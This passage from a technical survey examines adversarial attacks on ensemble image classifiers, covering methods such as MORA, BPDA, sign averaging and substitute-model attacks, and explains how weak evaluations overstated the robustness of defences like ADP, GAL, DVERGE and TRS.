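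Pang and colleagues claimed robustness to attackers who know everything about the model, but tested it with a weak attack of ten steps, each of size ε/10. These steps move a pixel by at most ε in total, so a run that starts at one end of the permitted range cannot reach the other. Yang and colleagues used 50 larger steps and five random starts, and measured 9.3% accuracy for a three-member ADP ensemble at the same ε.

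Kariyappa and Qureshi claimed only that GAL protects against transfer attacks. Their attacker knows the architecture, has the training data and uses a surrogate, or stand-in, ensemble of five networks. They reported no white-box results, so a later white-box failure should not count against their claim, though it does count against anyone who cites GAL as a general defence. In their own transfer tests, GAL reached 50.0%, while ensemble adversarial training, which trains on adversarial examples made with a separate fixed model, reached 65.9%. Combining the two reached 71.3%, so adding GAL improved on ensemble adversarial training alone.

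DVERGE was also mainly a defence against transfer attacks. Yang and colleagues report that their eight-member ensemble scored 65.0% against transfer attacks at ε = 0.03, but 10.7% against a white-box attack. The transfer score also depends on whether the attacker guesses how the ensemble was trained. Yang and colleagues used ordinary ensembles as surrogates to get the 65.0%, and when they trained the surrogates with DVERGE too, the score fell to 32.0%. GAL's eight-member score fell from 21.7% to 5.4% in the same comparison.

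Yang and colleagues' results also expose a gap in the original argument for diversity, because they show that an ensemble can be easy to fool even when few adversarial examples transfer between its members. In their three-member ensemble, only 3–6% of the adversarial examples that fooled one member also fooled another. By Kariyappa and Qureshi's reasoning, such low transfer should mean that the members' adversarial sets barely overlap and that the ensemble is hard to fool. But the white-box attack at the same budget left the ensemble with 2.2% robust accuracy.

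Low transfer means that an attack on one member rarely happens to fool the others as well. There may still be many perturbations that fool every member and that a deliberate search would find. Because the ensemble averages its members' probabilities, an attack may also succeed without fooling all of them.

*TRS* tests both kinds of attacker, and its main claim is white-box robustness, which it measures with eight attack methods. Its lead over DVERGE falls from 13.4 points at a budget of ε = 0.01 to 4.6 points at ε = 0.02, where TRS keeps 15.1% accuracy. Both budgets are below the usual 8/255 (about 0.03).

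### Why a cosine at one point proves little

The theory in *TRS* explains why misaligned gradients are not enough. A loss is β-smooth if moving the input by any distance d changes the gradient by at most βd. A linear loss has β = 0, and a large β allows a rough surface.

Suppose two members' gradients at an image both have length G and are perpendicular. Each has to change by only 0.71G for the two to line up, and on a β-smooth surface that requires moving at least 0.71G/β from the image. If this distance is greater than ε, the gradients cannot line up anywhere within the budget. If it is smaller, they may be perpendicular at the image but parallel at another point within the budget, so the cosine at the image is not enough to rule out alignment nearby.

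Decision boundaries can show the same problem. Two ensemble members could have saw-toothed boundaries that run side by side, with one sloping up wherever the other slopes down. Their gradients would be perpendicular almost everywhere, but any perturbation much longer than a tooth would cross both boundaries.

*TRS* turns this into an upper bound on the probability that a targeted ℓ2 attack on one model also succeeds on another:

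P(transfer) ≤ (ξ₁ + ξ₂) / ( ℓ_min − εB·(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε² )

Here ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the models' average losses on unaltered data, ℓ_min is the lowest loss of either model for the attacker's target label on such data, B is an upper limit on the length of the gradients, and S is the highest cosine similarity between the two models' gradients at any input. The bound holds only when the denominator is positive.

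The square root is the cosine of half the angle between the gradients, because the attacker's best shared direction bisects that angle. For perpendicular gradients it equals 0.71, the same 71% as for two equal gradients at right angles in the linear case. Going from identical to perpendicular gradients therefore lowers the bracket by about 15%, from 2 to 1.71, while halving B halves the whole εB term.

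An invented example shows how much smoothness matters. Suppose both average losses are 0.2, ℓ_min is 5, εB is 1 and βε² is 0.5. The bound is then 16% for identical gradients and 14% for perpendicular ones. If βε² rises to 3, the bound for perpendicular gradients exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

A companion theorem gives a lower bound, which implies that smooth models with similar gradients must share some adversarial examples. This guarantee also weakens as β grows, so on a rough surface the cosine between gradients does not establish whether attacks transfer. Both theorems give only sufficient conditions, so two rough models may still share few adversarial examples. Training does not automatically satisfy these conditions, because S, B and β are defined over all possible inputs, while the penalties act only on and around the training images.

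The experiments support the theory more directly than the bounds do. The paper includes an ensemble trained with the cosine penalty alone, and PGD with 50 steps reduced it to nothing:

| Training (CIFAR-10) | One-step attack, ε = 0.02 | PGD with 50 steps, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine penalty only | 56.1% | 0.0% |
| Cosine penalty, gradients shortened at the training image only | 35.8% | 15.7% |
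| Full TRS, gradients shortened throughout a neighbourhood | 44.2% | 50.5% |

PGD fooled the cosine-only ensemble on every image with half the budget, although that ensemble scored highest under the one-step attack. Gradient masking produced its high score. An evaluator who used only the one-step attack would rank the three ensembles almost in reverse.

### What else counts as diversity

The cosine leaves out more than smoothness. *On the Diversity of Adversarial Ensemble Learning* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) defines diversity as the amount by which combining the members reduces the worst loss that an attacker can inflict. This is the average of the worst losses when each member is attacked separately, minus the worst loss when the ensemble is attacked.

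They prove that computing this quantity exactly is NP-hard, even for two networks and squared loss. The proof turns a 3-SAT logic puzzle into a pair of networks, replacing "and" with a minimum and "or" with a maximum, so that one could tell from their exact diversity whether the puzzle has a solution. No known algorithm solves every such puzzle efficiently. Easy cases and good approximations may still exist, but a training method cannot simply compute the true diversity and maximise it.

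Guo and colleagues therefore approximate each member as linear around the image. Let eⱼ be member j's error there and gⱼ the gradient of its output. An attacker with budget ε can then raise the squared loss to

(|eⱼ| + ε‖gⱼ‖)² = eⱼ² + 2ε|eⱼ|‖gⱼ‖ + ε²‖gⱼ‖²

where ‖·‖ is the dual of the norm that limits the attacker. The same formula holds for the ensemble, with the average error ē and the average gradient ḡ. Subtracting it from the members' average gives

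ensemble loss = average member loss − prediction diversity − cross diversity − gradient diversity

with

- prediction diversity = mean(eⱼ²) − ē²
- cross diversity = 2ε · ( mean(|eⱼ|‖gⱼ‖) − |ē|‖ḡ‖ )
- gradient diversity = ε² · ( mean(‖gⱼ‖²) − ‖ḡ‖² )

Prediction diversity does not depend on ε, so it dominates when ε is small, and the terms that involve gradients become dominant as ε grows. A similar split can be derived for cross-entropy with two classes, but it has no separate prediction term.

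They also construct two ensembles with the same average cosine and average member loss but different ensemble losses. In both, the input is (1, 0), the correct output is 1 and the ℓ2 budget is 2.

| Members | Cosine | Average member loss | Gradient diversity | Cross diversity | Ensemble loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − 3x₂ | −0.45 | 24 | 16.0 | 0 | 8.0 |
| 1.23x₁ + 1.99x₂ and 1.23x₁ − 1.99x₂ | −0.45 | 24 | 15.8 | 1.0 | 7.2 |

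The ensemble with slightly less gradient diversity has the lower loss because its cross diversity more than compensates. This is a sound counterexample to using the cosine, or gradient diversity as a whole, to measure robustness.

More diversity is not always better, because the average member loss it is subtracted from can rise with it. In the first ensemble, much of the diversity comes from the member x₁ − 3x₂ being far more fragile than its partner, with a worst loss of 40 against 8. The decomposition assumes that the ensemble averages its members' outputs, so it doesn't cover voting or random selection. It also treats the members as linear, so it leaves out the curvature that *TRS* identifies as half of the problem.

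Guo and colleagues used their analysis to design a training method that combines adversarial training with a diversity term like ADP's, applied to adversarial examples instead of the original images. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.03, their eight-member ensemble kept 47.9% robust accuracy, while GAL and ADP ensembles kept none. But the GAL and ADP ensembles had no adversarial training, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of diversity. In their more informative ablation, removing the diversity term lowered robust accuracy under an adaptive-step PGD attack from 52.0% to 50.8%, so nearly all the protection came from adversarial training.

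### Members of different kinds

A defender can also get mismatched gradients without a special loss, by combining different kinds of model. *SHIELD-IDS* (Zaman and Shahzad, 2026) does this for intrusion detection, where a classifier labels network traffic as malicious or benign. It combines a neural network, a support vector machine and logistic regression with three models built from decision trees: a random forest, XGBoost and LightGBM. One filter rejects unusual inputs and another smooths the features before the six models vote.

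Zaman and Shahzad argue that the trees make the ensemble harder to attack because their gradients are zero almost everywhere. They are right about the gradients, but this doesn't show that the ensemble is harder to attack. Suppose a tree labels a connection as malicious when its average packet exceeds 500 bytes. The output is constant around 499 bytes and around 501, so the gradient is zero at both, but moving from one to the other reverses the label. An attacker with the model can read the threshold from the tree. A zero gradient shows that gradient-based search will fail, but not how far the input is from the threshold.

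To support their claim, they would have to attack the trees with a method that doesn't need gradients, and neither of their attacks does this. They used the fast gradient sign method only on the neural network. They used ZOO on the random forest, but ZOO estimates a gradient by moving each feature up and down by a small amount h and comparing the outputs. For a forest, this estimate is also zero unless h is large enough to cross a threshold.

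The results are not encouraging either. On the CIC-IDS-2017 traffic dataset, the full defence scored 84.5% under attack, which is lower than the support vector machine (86.5%) and logistic regression (86.0%) scored with no defence. Zaman and Shahzad emphasise a gain of 17.4 percentage points over the undefended neural network, but that network scored 72.0%, so the gain is 12.5 points.

Even these accuracies may mean little. Logistic regression scored 69.4% on clean data, so its higher score under attack suggests that the two test sets had different mixes of traffic. The support vector machine's accuracy, precision and F1 score exactly match those of a classifier that gives every input the same label when 86.5% of inputs have that label. This assumes that the scores are averages weighted by class size, which would explain why recall equals accuracy in every row. On the same assumption, the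 full defence's figures fit a system that misclassified every input from the smaller class. Such a system would have either missed every attack or raised an alarm on all the benign traffic, depending on which class was smaller.

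## How does weighting members separately restore the attack?

Attacks on mismatched ensembles usually fail when they follow the gradient of a single joint loss. But a white-box attacker can read each member's logits and gradients separately, and only has to change the combined answer. *Strength in Numbers* used part of this freedom by attacking the members' margins, and doubled the number of iterations until accuracy stopped falling. Using margins avoids saturation, but the attacker still has to choose how to weight each member.

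MORA, the model-reweighing attack of Yu and colleagues, gives each member a new weight at every step, based on how strongly the ensemble's output depends on it.

### The weights

Let hₘ be member m's margin and h_E the ensemble's margin, calculated in the same way from the combined scores. If the ensemble averages probabilities, h_E is the gap between two average probabilities, so it lies between −1 and 1. The attack succeeds once h_E is negative. The weight of member m is

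ωₘ = ∂h_E / ∂hₘ

which is large when a small fall in the member's margin would cause a large fall in the ensemble's.

When an ensemble averages its members' probabilities, let p be one member's probability for the true class and r its probability for the rival, the most likely other class. As the rival's logit rises, p falls at a rate of pr and r rises at a rate of r(1−r), so the gap between them closes at a rate of r(1+p−r). The member contributes 1/M of that rate to the ensemble.

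| Combination rule | Weight of a member that is still right | Weight of a member that is already wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging probabilities | r(1+p−r) / M | 0 |
| Voting | r(1+p−r) / (0.1M), with p and r from logits divided by 0.1 | 0 |
| Averaging logits | 1 | 0 |

Averaged logits need no formula, because every member's margin has the same effect on the average. Yu and colleagues added the zeros in the last column, which do not come from the derivative, to stop the attack from working on members it has already fooled.

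Under voting, the small divisor makes the weights very unequal. With two classes, a member with a margin of 0.5 gets almost 150 times the weight of a member with a margin of 1. MORA therefore mainly attacks the member closest to changing its vote, and moves on when that vote changes. Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020) had proposed a simpler attack of this kind in *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*. At each step, this attack targets only one of the members that still predict the true class, the one that gives that class the lowest probability.

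MORA puts the weighted members and the ordinary ensemble output into one loss:

L = CE( λ · norm( Σₘ ωₘzₘ ) + (1−λ) · norm( z_E ), y )

CE is cross-entropy, zₘ is member m's vector of logits and z_E is the ensemble's combined output. The mixing parameter λ runs from 0, which uses only the combined output, to 1, which uses only the weighted members. The function norm divides a vector of scores by the gap between the true class's score and that of the highest-scoring other class, so that the gap becomes 1. This keeps the cross-entropy from saturating and makes only the relative sizes of the weights matter. If the gap is negative, norm returns zero. The attack treats the weights and the divisors as constants when it computes the gradient.

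With two classes, the weighted sum of the members' margin gradients equals the gradient of h_E by the chain rule, so in exact arithmetic an attack without the switch would take the same steps as PGD on the combined output. MORA's advantage in that case must come from the switch and from normalisation, which keeps tiny gradients usable. With more classes, the weights also matter because they take into account only each member's strongest rival class.

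### One step with three members

Suppose three members average their probabilities over two classes, and consider a single pixel. The numbers are invented.

| Member | Margin | Probability of true class | ∂h_E/∂hₘ | MORA's weight | Change in margin per unit rise in the pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 4.7% | 0.0301 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 6 | 99.75% | 0.00164 | 0.00164 | +4 |
| 3 | 8 | 99.97% | 0.00022 | 0.00022 | +1 |

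The average probability of the true class is 68%, so the ensemble is right. PGD on the combined output adds up all three effects:

−0.0301 + 4 × 0.00164 + 0.00022 ≈ −0.023

The ensemble's margin falls as the pixel value rises, so PGD increases the pixel value. This is the right direction for a very small step, but continuing in it never makes the attack succeed. Member 1 is already wrong, and its probability for the correct class can fall by at most 4.7 percentage points, while the other two members grow more confident in that class. The average probability therefore stays above two thirds however far PGD goes in this direction.

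MORA leaves out member 1 and gets 4 × 0.00164 + 0.00022 ≈ +0.007, so it lowers the pixel value. If the margins keep changing at the same rates, they are −1, −2 and 6 after a two-unit decrease. The average probability of the true class is then 46% and the ensemble is wrong, although member 3 still gives that class a probability of almost 100%.

The direction also depends on λ. After normalisation, the weighted members contribute a slope of +0.58 and the combined output a slope of −0.06, so MORA lowers the pixel value for any λ above about 0.1. Yu and colleagues try λ = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, with up to 100 steps for each. Of these, only λ = 0 starts in the wrong direction in this example.

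MORA gives no weight to a member that is already wrong, which does not always help the attack. When an ensemble averages logits, making that member more wrong still pushes the average towards a wrong answer. Mixing in the ensemble's combined output restores some of the member's influence.

The rest of the algorithm resembles other modern versions of PGD. It begins at a random point, adds momentum and shrinks the step size from 2ε towards zero. It also checks the ensemble's prediction at each step and stops as soon as it is wrong. The strongest variant adds nine targeted runs of 100 steps, one for each wrong class in CIFAR-10, which brings the total to 1,400 steps.

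Targeting a class is useful because an ensemble can be right when every member is wrong. Suppose three members each give the correct class, "cat", a probability of 40%, and put the other 60% on "dog", "frog" and "ship" respectively. All three are wrong, but their average is 40% for "cat" and 20% for each of the others. An attack that pushes all the members towards "dog" avoids this problem.

### What the attack exposed

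Yu and colleagues tested published ensembles on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.01 in ℓ∞. Each ensemble listed below averages its members' probabilities, and none had adversarial training. The initial score is the robust accuracy that the attack had to lower. Most of these scores came from the defences' own designers.

| Ensemble | Initial score | PGD, 500 steps | AutoAttack | Strongest MORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
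| ADP, 3 members | 29.1% | 6.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| GAL, 8 members | 56.3% | 53.4% | 37.5% | 27.4% |
| DVERGE, 3 members | 47.4% | 44.5% | 30.6% | 25.3% |
| DVERGE, 8 members | 59.6% | 59.1% | 56.7% | 55.6% |

The effect of weighting members separately varies widely between defences. PGD with more steps and restarts removed most of the apparent robustness of ADP, which diversifies the members' wrong answers. AutoAttack then removed nearly all the rest, leaving less than a percentage point for MORA to remove. The initial score of 29.1% is well below the 48.4% originally published for ADP at the same budget, so the table may understate how far ADP's robustness was exaggerated.

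The strongest evidence for weighting comes from ensembles trained with GAL, which penalises agreement between the members' gradients. MORA's ordinary 500-step version reduced the eight-member ensemble's accuracy to 28.7%, while Adaptive Auto Attack, which allows up to 12,000 steps, reduced it only to 36.5%. Treating the members separately was therefore more effective than searching longer along the usual gradients.

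The eight-member DVERGE ensemble's score fell by only four points, so most of its robustness at this budget appears to be real. But the budget is only about a third of the usual 8/255. Yu and colleagues found that at ε = 0.02, most of the ensemble defences they tested had a robust accuracy at or near 0%. On CIFAR-100, ε = 0.01 had the same effect.

Their results for TRS, which combines misaligned gradients with smooth losses, are harder to interpret. No trained models were available, so they trained their own from the official code. None of these ensembles reached half of the 50.5% robust accuracy reported in the original paper, and the eight-member version classified only 73% of unaltered images correctly. MORA reduced that version's robust accuracy from 23.6% to 15.6%, but this is weak evidence about the original models.

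MORA is also fast. On the three-member DVERGE ensemble, it needed 7 steps to beat the results that PGD and AutoAttack's two main gradient losses reached in 500 steps. It needed 10 steps for eight-member DVERGE and 31 for eight-member GAL.

In an ablation on the same three ensembles, the attack without reweighing made faster progress at first but improved little after about 10 steps, while full MORA continued to find adversarial examples. This makes sense if the early successes are images on which almost any reasonable direction will fool the ensemble. On harder images, some members are already wrong and others are far from their decision boundaries, so the choice of which members to attack matters more.

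### Fooling a minority is often enough

Yu and colleagues found that an attacker usually doesn't have to fool most members of an ensemble unless the ensemble votes, though designers of diverse ensembles have tended to assume that the attacker must. In ensembles of eight, fooling three members was usually enough when the ensemble averaged probabilities, and two when it averaged logits.

With two classes, an ensemble that averages probabilities is right only if the true class averages more than 50%. If three of eight members are certain of the wrong class, the other five must therefore give the true class more than 80% on average. If two members are certain and wrong, the other six must give it more than about 67%. Averaging logits doesn't cap each member's influence, so even fewer wrong members can be enough to make the ensemble wrong.

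The same effect caused a problem in *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection* (2022), which looked for inputs that fool several networks at once to help choose networks that rarely fail together. An ordinary attack on the averaged output could succeed by fooling only one network by a large margin. The paper therefore gave each network its own loss and summed the losses.

The number of members that still classify images correctly under attack is a poor measure of an ensemble's robustness. An attack could leave six of eight members correct on every image and still reduce the ensemble's accuracy to zero.

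### The combination rule that looks worst

Averaging logits was the most robust rule in these tests, even though it lets an attacker succeed by fooling the fewest members. The attacker is limited by the size of the perturbation, not the number of members fooled, and making two members wrong by a huge margin can take a larger perturbation than making four members slightly wrong.

Yu and colleagues applied each combination rule to the same 12 sets of trained members: ADP, GAL, DVERGE and TRS, with three, five and eight members each. The averages over all 12, calculated from their results at ε = 0.01, are:

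| Combination rule | Initial score | Under strongest MORA | Overestimate in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probabilities | 35.1% | 16.9% | 18.2 |
| Voting | 34.8% | 13.6% | 21.2 |
| Averaging logits | 26.8% | 20.5% | 6.2 |

Averaged logits scored best under the stronger attack, but anyone choosing a rule by the initial scores would have rejected them. This may help explain why all four defences' designers reported results for averaged probabilities.

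MORA also had little advantage over AutoAttack when the ensembles averaged logits, with AutoAttack coming within one point of the strongest MORA variant on all 12 ensembles. This is expected from the weights, because every member's margin has the same effect on an average of logits, so an attack on the combined output already weights the members correctly. Averaging logits does not guarantee an accurate first measurement, though, as GAL's initial scores were still 15 to 25 points too high.

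Devvrit and colleagues found the opposite ranking for adversarially trained members. They combined three CIFAR-10 networks, one trained with PGD-based adversarial training and the others with two of its variants, TRADES and MART. At ε = 8/255, the ensemble's robust accuracy was 51.9% when it added logits and 57.4% when it voted. On the adversarial examples made against the added logits, the TRADES and MART networks still classified about two thirds correctly, but the PGD network classified only 48.8% correctly. When the PGD network was wrong, its margins were large enough to outweigh the other two networks in the sum.

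This fits the linear model, in which a member with unusually large gradients reduces the benefit of averaging logits. Voting limits the damage because each member has only one vote. When Devvrit and colleagues chose members from five defences of almost equal robustness, the best ensembles from the two methods scored much closer together, at 57.9% for added logits and 59.2% for voting. Averaging logits is therefore a good default for similar members, but risky when one member is much weaker or has much larger logits. The voting scores are less certain because attacks on a vote must rely on approximations.

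### Counting signs instead of computing weights

Ravikumar and colleagues' sign averaging is a simpler remedy for voting ensembles, because it moves each pixel in the direction given by the sign of most members' gradients. They also tested a stricter method, which changes a pixel only where all the signs agree.

Requiring all members to agree on a gradient's sign becomes too strict as the ensemble grows. If the signs were independent, three members would agree on 25% of pixels and eight on less than 1%, which would leave nearly all of an ℓ∞ budget unused. Real gradients are not independent, but Ravikumar and colleagues did find that this attack became less effective with more members. Sign averaging was the most successful attack across their ensembles. One of the methods it beat averages gradients only from members that voted for the winning class, which is similar to using MORA's switch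 without its weights.

In the three-member example, sign averaging lowers the pixel value, as MORA does, because this reduces two of the three margins. The unanimous method does not change the pixel. Sign averaging ignores how close each member is to changing its answer. Suppose five members vote between two classes, two are already wrong, and a third is close to its boundary. The attacker needs to fool only that third member, but under sign averaging the gradient signs of the other four can outweigh its sign at every pixel, whereas MORA would give the third member nearly all the weight.

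Yu and colleagues compare MORA with five other attacks, but not with sign averaging, so its disadvantage is inferred rather than measured. Sign averaging takes only a few lines of code, which makes it a useful first check on a voting ensemble.

### When the attacker wants to fool every member

Some attackers do need to fool all the members, for example if they don't know which one will classify the image. Bui, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization*, treat each member as a separate goal. The standard method for several goals chooses non-negative weights w₁ to w_M that add up to 1 and make the combined gradient as short as possible:

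minimise ‖ Σₘ wₘgₘ ‖²

where gₘ is the gradient of member m's loss. Unless the minimum is zero, a small step along the resulting vector raises every member's loss.

An ordinary sum follows the member with the largest gradient. The shortest combination has the opposite fault, because it gives most weight to the member with the smallest gradient. In an ensemble of four different networks, Bui and colleagues measured an average gradient length of about 1 for EfficientNet and between 4 and 7 for the others. EfficientNet received 53% of the weight on average. Compared with equal weighting, the attack fooled EfficientNet more often and the other three less often.

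TA-MOO adds a penalty for giving weight to members that the current image already fools. Its tests used CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and adversarially trained members.

| How the attack weights members | Images that fooled all four members |
|---|---|
| Shortest combined gradient | 25.2% |
| Equal weights | 28.2% |
| PCGrad, which removes conflicting parts of gradients | 28.3% |
| MinMax, which favours the member with the lowest loss | 35.8% |
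| TA-MOO | 38.0% |

Removing conflicts between gradients barely helped the attack here, while shifting effort to members that still classified the input correctly added nearly 10 points. The members may have had few conflicts to remove. Devvrit and colleagues compared the perturbations that PGD made against different adversarially trained networks and found average cosine similarities between 0.20 and 0.51 for each pair. PCGrad might help more against members trained to have opposing gradients, but Bui and colleagues did not test such members.

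TA-MOO and MORA both stop attacking members that already misclassify the image, but their success rates measure different things. As the "cat" example shows, an image can fool every member without fooling the ensemble, or fool the ensemble while some members still classify it correctly. TA-MOO's 38% success rate therefore does not imply a robust accuracy of 62%.

### Newer weighting schemes

Recent work on attacking several models at once has focused on transfer attacks, in which the attacker combines surrogate models to fool an unknown target. Attacking a weighted average of logits goes back to *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), which kept the weights fixed. *Harmonizing Intra-coherence and Inter-divergence in Ensemble Attacks for Adversarial Transferability* (2025) updates them during the attack, based on how consistent each surrogate's gradients are and how much they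 differ from the others'. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) benchmarked transfer attacks and found high success rates for methods that adapt to the surrogates' gradients.

Other methods change the gradients themselves. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) masks them by image area before merging, to reduce interference. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) designs physical camouflage against object detectors. It adjusts conflicting gradients, whereas earlier methods discarded the conflicting parts.

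Adding surrogates may help more than improving their weights. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) drew four models at random from a pool of 20 at each step and averaged their logits equally. On ImageNet, this fooled eight unseen targets 88.4% of the time on average, compared with 72.6% when the same four models were used at every step and 79.8% for SVRE, a method that adjusts for differences between the surrogates' gradients. Using all 20 models at every step raised the rate to 93.2% but took five times the computation.

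None of these methods directly replaces MORA for testing a known ensemble. A transfer attacker cannot calculate how much each member affects the target's answer, so they have to choose weights that favour perturbations that work on many models. A white-box evaluator knows the members and the combination rule, and can look for the easiest way to change that ensemble's answer.

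## How do surrogate models and smoothed objectives get round hidden gradients?

MORA and similar attacks weight the members' gradients, which helps only if those gradients carry some information. A decision tree's gradient is zero almost everywhere, and some networks have gradients that are random or change abruptly from one point to the next. In these cases, an attacker can compute gradients on a surrogate model that is easier to attack, or average the target's loss over a neighbourhood to smooth out small-scale roughness. Either way, the attacker must check each candidate input against the original model.

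### Training a substitute on the target's answers

An attacker who can submit inputs can train a surrogate to copy the target. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* shows how to do this using only the target's labels. The attacker collects about 100 images, has the target label them and trains a substitute network F on the answers. Each image x then produces a new one:

x_new = x + λ · sign( ∇ₓF_y(x) )

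Here F_y is the substitute's probability for the label y that the target gave, and λ is a step size. The new images lie in directions where the substitute's output changes quickly, so the target's labels for them help locate the target's decision boundary. The attacker repeats the process, doubling the set each time. Querying the target on random noise instead did not work.

On handwritten digits, an attack using a substitute model needed 800 queries to fool a classifier hosted by Amazon 96% of the time and one hosted by Google 89% of the time. It allowed large perturbations, with ε = 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1, nearly ten times 8/255. The attack also defeated defensive distillation, which shrinks a network's gradients near its training images. A single gradient step computed on an undistilled substitute fooled the distilled network, although a step computed on the distilled network itself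 did not.

Decision trees are harder to copy than four other kinds of model. After nine rounds, a neural-network substitute agreed with a tree on 63% of test images, compared with 78–82% for the others. The substitute still gives the attacker a gradient where the tree has none.

Comparing a substitute attack with a direct attack can also expose misleading gradients. The paper did this for two digit classifiers adversarially trained on one-step attacks:

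| ε in training | ε in the attack | Success of direct attack | Success through a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.1% | 38.5% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.6% | 10.3% |

The substitute did better in the first row although the direct attacker knew more, so the target's gradients must have been not very useful for finding adversarial images. When training and attack both used ε = 0.3, the substitute succeeded on only 1.3% of images. The paper treats this as a sign of real robustness, but the attacks took only one step, and training against one-step attacks can distort the loss surface.

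A substitute learns more from logits than from labels. Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018), in *Stochastic Substitute Training*, add random noise r to each image and train the substitute to minimise the average of

‖ z_target(x + r) − z_substitute(x + r) ‖²

The noisy copies show how the target's scores change around each image, even where the label stays the same. On an undefended digit classifier, successful perturbations had an average ℓ2 length of 1.57 with the noise and 3.10 without it, compared with 1.25 for a white-box attack.

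They also attacked a CIFAR-10 network with thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.33 becomes 1110000000. As the pixel value rises, the code changes only in jumps and is constant between them, so it has no useful gradient.

| Surrogate | Success rate | Average ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|
| Four networks trained on the target's logits | 100% | 2.79 |
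| Four independently trained networks | 39% | 7.47 |
| One network trained on the target's labels, ε = 8/255 | 1% | 1.73 |
| The same network, ε = 64/255 | 69% | 13.12 |

The comparison somewhat favours the first method. Hashemi and colleagues checked the target at every step of that attack and kept the smallest perturbation that fooled it, whereas they used the label-trained network for only a single gradient step. The 100% figure was also not obtained within the usual limit of ε = 8/255. A perturbation that changes every colour value by 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of 1.74, and the average successful perturbation was longer than that. The experiment shows that a substitute can recover a usable gradient, but not how robust the network is at the usual limit.

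### Why near copies transfer

Let h be the target's margin and hₛ the surrogate's. Suppose the two differ by at most τ everywhere within the budget:

| h(x + δ) − hₛ(x + δ) | ≤ τ

If the surrogate's and target's margins differ by at most τ on every allowed perturbation, any perturbation that pushes the surrogate's margin below −τ must also make the target's margin negative. If τ is 0.5, the attacker only has to make the surrogate wrong by more than 0.5. An independently trained network may agree with the target on nearly every ordinary photograph and still have a large τ, because their margins can differ widely on perturbed images. Its adversarial examples may still transfer, but this isn't guaranteed.

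This explains why Hashemi and colleagues require a larger margin on the substitute after a failed run, and why a substitute's accuracy is a poor guide to its usefulness. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks*, a substitute that classified only 81% of digits correctly produced examples that its target misclassified 84% of the time.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues warn that giving a surrogate the same architecture as the target is not enough, since networks with different starting weights can differ greatly internally. They observe that the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. An attack that succeeds on half the images leaves a measured robust accuracy of 50%, so it cannot refute a claim of 50% or less.

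This rule of thumb often fails for ordinary networks. Ravikumar and colleagues' copies of ResNet-18, for example, shared about 90% of their adversarial examples. The rule matters more for defended models. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) reports a defence whose accuracy hardly changed under a transfer attack, although its true robust accuracy was 0%.

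Training the surrogate on the defence's outputs narrows the gap. Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues did this for nine defences in *Beware the Black-Box* (2020). On CIFAR-10, seven of them improved on an undefended network by less than 25 percentage points under the same kind of attack. The ADP ensemble did slightly worse than the undefended network.

Buffer Zones, an ensemble defence, did much better. Each member applies its own secret transformation to the image, and the ensemble rejects any image on which the members disagree. The eight-member version gained 67 points under one attack but lost 17 points of accuracy on unaltered images. Mahmood and colleagues point out that a rejected image gives the attacker no class label to train on. The gain does not carry over to a white-box attacker, who would know the transformations.

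### Replacing only the part that breaks the gradient

A white-box attacker only needs to approximate the part of the target that breaks the gradient, g, rather than copy the whole model. In Athalye and colleagues' method, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), the attacker runs the input through the real model, including g. To compute the gradient backwards through the model, they replace g with a smooth function that behaves like it.

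If g only cleans up the image, so that g(x) ≈ x, the substitute can be the identity function:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

Suppose g rounds pixel values to the nearest 0.1, and a pixel is at 0.33. The network f receives 0.3, and the true gradient with respect to the pixel is zero. BPDA takes f's gradient at 0.3 and applies it to the unrounded 0.33. If the attack adds 0.01 per step, three steps take the pixel to 0.36. The network now receives 0.4, so the attack has crossed a jump it could not have found by following the true gradient.

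Using the smooth function in both the forward and backward passes is simpler than BPDA but usually less effective. The attacker is then attacking a slightly different model, and the differences can build up through the later layers. With BPDA, those layers receive the same values as in the real model. Athalye and colleagues found that the two-way replacement was many times less effective than BPDA against thermometer encoding, and completely ineffective against a defence that cleans images with a generative model.

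Thermometer encoding's designers tested it with their own attack, which left 50% robust accuracy at ε = 0.031. Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding's jumps with ramps in the backward pass, and their attack left 1% at half that budget. When the encoding was combined with adversarial training, robust accuracy fell from 80% to 30%. Adversarial training alone kept about 50%, so adding the encoding had made the network less robust.

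BPDA depends on finding a good approximation. Defense-GAN uses an iterative search to replace each digit image with the closest one that a generative network can produce, and BPDA succeeded against it on only 45% of images.

To attack an ensemble, an attacker may need to replace the combination rule. EMPIR takes a majority vote of three networks that store numbers at different precisions. Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD on the average of the three networks' probabilities, then tested the resulting inputs on the real vote, where accuracy fell to 1.5% at ε = 0.031. This surrogate could have failed, because a perturbation can lower the correct class's average probability by fooling one network badly without changing the majority vote. Zhang and colleagues likewise transferred attacks from a version of their target with simpler aggregation.

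Tramèr and colleagues tested a second ensemble, which gave each member a different yes-or-no task and compared the answers with a code for each class. Its implementation applied a sigmoid function and then took logarithms, which made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing both steps, using a margin loss and adding targeted runs with restarts cut robust accuracy from a reported 57% to under 5%.

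### Smoothing the loss

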